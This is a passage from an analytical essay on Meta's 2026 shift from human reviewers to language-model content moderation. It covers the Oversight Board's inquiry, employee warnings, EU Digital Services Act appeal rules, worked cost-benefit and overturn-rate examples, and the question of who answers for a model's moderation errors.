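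The Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to Meta's plans in March 2026 in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less disturbing work for reviewers, but worried that language models would in effect decide what people may say without necessarily putting human rights first. They asked for regular audits of how the models actually performed, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including results for different cultures and conflict zones. They also said that moderation needs independent oversight whether people or AI systems do it.

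This position leaves open whether a model may make the final decision within the company. On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced an inquiry that covers this question. It asked the public when systems should send cases to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. The inquiry will produce guidance for the whole industry, based partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system.

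That access should let the Board see problems that outsiders can't, but readers may have to take some of its findings on trust if the evidence stays confidential. The Board will also hear appeals against the system's decisions, which could be awkward if Meta followed the Board's advice when designing the system.

### Meta's rollout in 2026

On 19 March 2026, Meta said it would deploy more advanced AI systems over "the next few years", once each consistently performed better than the company's existing methods. It also planned to rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that had supplied reviewers.

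Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. The paper doesn't say whether Meta's published error figures came from these comparisons. People will still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Users can still appeal the removal of a post, but Meta does not promise that a person will hear those appeals.

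凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from June, cites four people familiar with Meta's plans. They said that language models had replaced about half of human review requests that year, and that Meta might cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first of these changes to 2025. These percentages apply to work that people used to do, not to all of Meta's moderation, much of which was already automated.

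Meta's shift from human reviewers to AI moderation could save it billions of dollars a year, though the company denies that cost is the reason. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), some people inside Meta thought the rollout was too fast and the performance measures inadequate, which Meta also disputes. The company had been using Google's Gemini and told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models can decide the same post differently under the same policy, so the switch could change which posts stay up even if the Community Standards stay the same.

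Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. As it uses fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions for training and checking the models.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the models missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. They described the remaining staff as "skeleton teams". *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, but Harrison Dupré gives those fractions as the share of staff who remained. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said even users who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anyone who could help with a nuanced case.

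Meta replied that in its tests the systems found more violations than people and made fewer mistakes. It also said that users could appeal and that claims of political bias were baseless. Anonymous employees cannot establish an error rate, and they may hear mostly about cases that went wrong. But they are well placed to know whether anyone is left to fix those cases, which Meta's test results do not address.

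The monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count doesn't show how many of the takedowns were mistakes or whether language models were responsible, and it may have risen partly because more people started reporting takedowns to the group.

APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that cuts to Meta's safety teams are especially dangerous for users in the Global South, where moderation was already understaffed and responses to appeals were slow or inadequate. Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, some of them in those teams.

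### Three ways to divide the work

A model can advise a reviewer, who then decides. On the ads site, it might mark the kitten post as a likely violation, point to the £60 and quote the rule. The reviewer officially makes the decision, but a million posts take about 5,600 hours to review even at 20 seconds each, and someone working that fast may approve whatever the model suggests. The site could test for this by occasionally inserting deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

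A model can also decide most posts itself and escalate the rest to people. The model's confidence is not enough to choose which ones, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. If p is the chance that a decision is wrong, L is the harm a wrong decision would cause and c is the cost of a human review that would catch the mistake, then the review is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

Suppose a review costs £1 and the model has a 2% chance of being wrong. If wrongly removing an ad for a lamp would cost the user £20, the expected harm is 40p, so the site can let the model decide. If wrongly closing a shop's account would cost the owner £5,000, the expected harm is £100 and a person should check first. Political speech is much harder to put a price on, but the same reasoning supports Meta's choice to have people make the final decision on account appeals.

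An escalated case must also reach someone with the power to resolve it. For some of Meta's exceptions, that is its specialist team, not an ordinary reviewer.

In the most automated arrangement, a model also decides appeals. This can work when the user has new information. For example, if a user whose ad was removed sends a vet's bill, even the model that removed the ad may restore it under a rule that allows veterinary costs.

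The same model is much less useful when the user has no new information to add. Suppose 1,000 such users appeal wrongful removals. If the model repeats its first verdict 95% of the time, it will restore 50 posts. An independent reviewer who is right 85% of the time would restore 850. A different model would probably restore more than 50, but if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it would restore fewer than its overall accuracy suggests.

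According to 凤凰网, Meta's reviewers have usually handled appeals. If a model handled them instead, it would also control access to the Oversight Board, because users must exhaust Meta's internal appeals before going to the Board.

### Appeals under European law

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act bars all but the smallest platforms from leaving appeals entirely to a model. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision, including a decision to leave up a post they reported. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it promptly.

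The word "supervise" is ambiguous. A person who reads every complaint clearly supervises the decisions, but someone who approves a model's answers in batches may not, and would have little chance of noticing a mistake.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or up to 180 for very complex disputes. Users pay little or nothing, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding, unlike the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts.

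Appeals Centre Europe, one of these certified bodies, has an overturn rate of 59% overall and 52% for removed content. These rates are weak evidence about language models because users choose which decisions to dispute, and the figures combine decisions by reviewers, classifiers and other software.

The overturn rate can rise when moderation improves. Suppose a platform replaces its reviewers with a model that makes half as many wrongful removals. The model also writes clearer explanations, which persuade most users with weak cases not to go to the dispute body. The table shows what could happen to 1,000 removals if half the users with good cases dispute the decision and the body always decides correctly.

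| | Reviewers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongful removals that users dispute | 50 | 25 |
| Correct removals that users dispute | 90 | 19 |
| Overturn rate | 36% | 57% |

Appeals Centre Europe could learn more by recording how the platform made each disputed decision. Platforms already have to tell users whether they used automated means, but that term covers image matching and older classifiers as well as language models. If platforms named the type of system, the centre could compare how often it overturns decisions made by each method on similar posts under the same policy. But users may be more likely to dispute a machine's decisions than a person's, so these rates would not measure errors directly.

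### Who answers for a model's decisions

Neumann and colleagues would restrict models further than EU law does. They argue that users should be able to contest moderation decisions, and that a language model cannot take responsibility for what it produces. They therefore think models should only assist people's decisions or supplement their discussions.

A platform that lets a model decide is responsible for the model's mistakes, just as it was for those of its reviewers. When the Oversight Board overturns a removal, it orders Meta to restore the post, and the Digital Services Act places its duties on the platform whether a person or a machine made the decision. A model cannot compensate a user or face discipline for a bad decision, but frontline reviewers have never answered to users either. Many work for contractors, and users don't learn their names.

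Neumann and colleagues still have a point, because responsibility means little unless someone can find out what went wrong and correct it. People involved in moderation can also raise problems that nobody thought to test for. A reviewer can tell a supervisor that a rule is producing absurd results, and Meta's employees were able to tell a newspaper that whole teams had disappeared. If models do nearly all the work, fewer people will be able to notice such problems.

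Requiring the platform to name a team responsible for each type of decision a model makes would be better than requiring a person to approve every verdict. A reviewer with 20 seconds and no power to depart from the rules would mainly be there to take the blame for mistakes. The team would need the authority to reverse verdicts and suspend the model, and enough people to hear appeals. With such a team in place, a model could reasonably decide most ordinary posts.

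The case for leaving the decision to people is stronger when values conflict, as they did over the German immigration post. The Board's members can defend their choice in public and change their minds after hearing from the people it affects.

Meta says that people oversee its systems and make the hardest decisions. If its employees are right that some teams no longer exist and that users can't reach anyone who can help, Meta is still responsible for its models' mistakes but has lost much of its ability to correct them.
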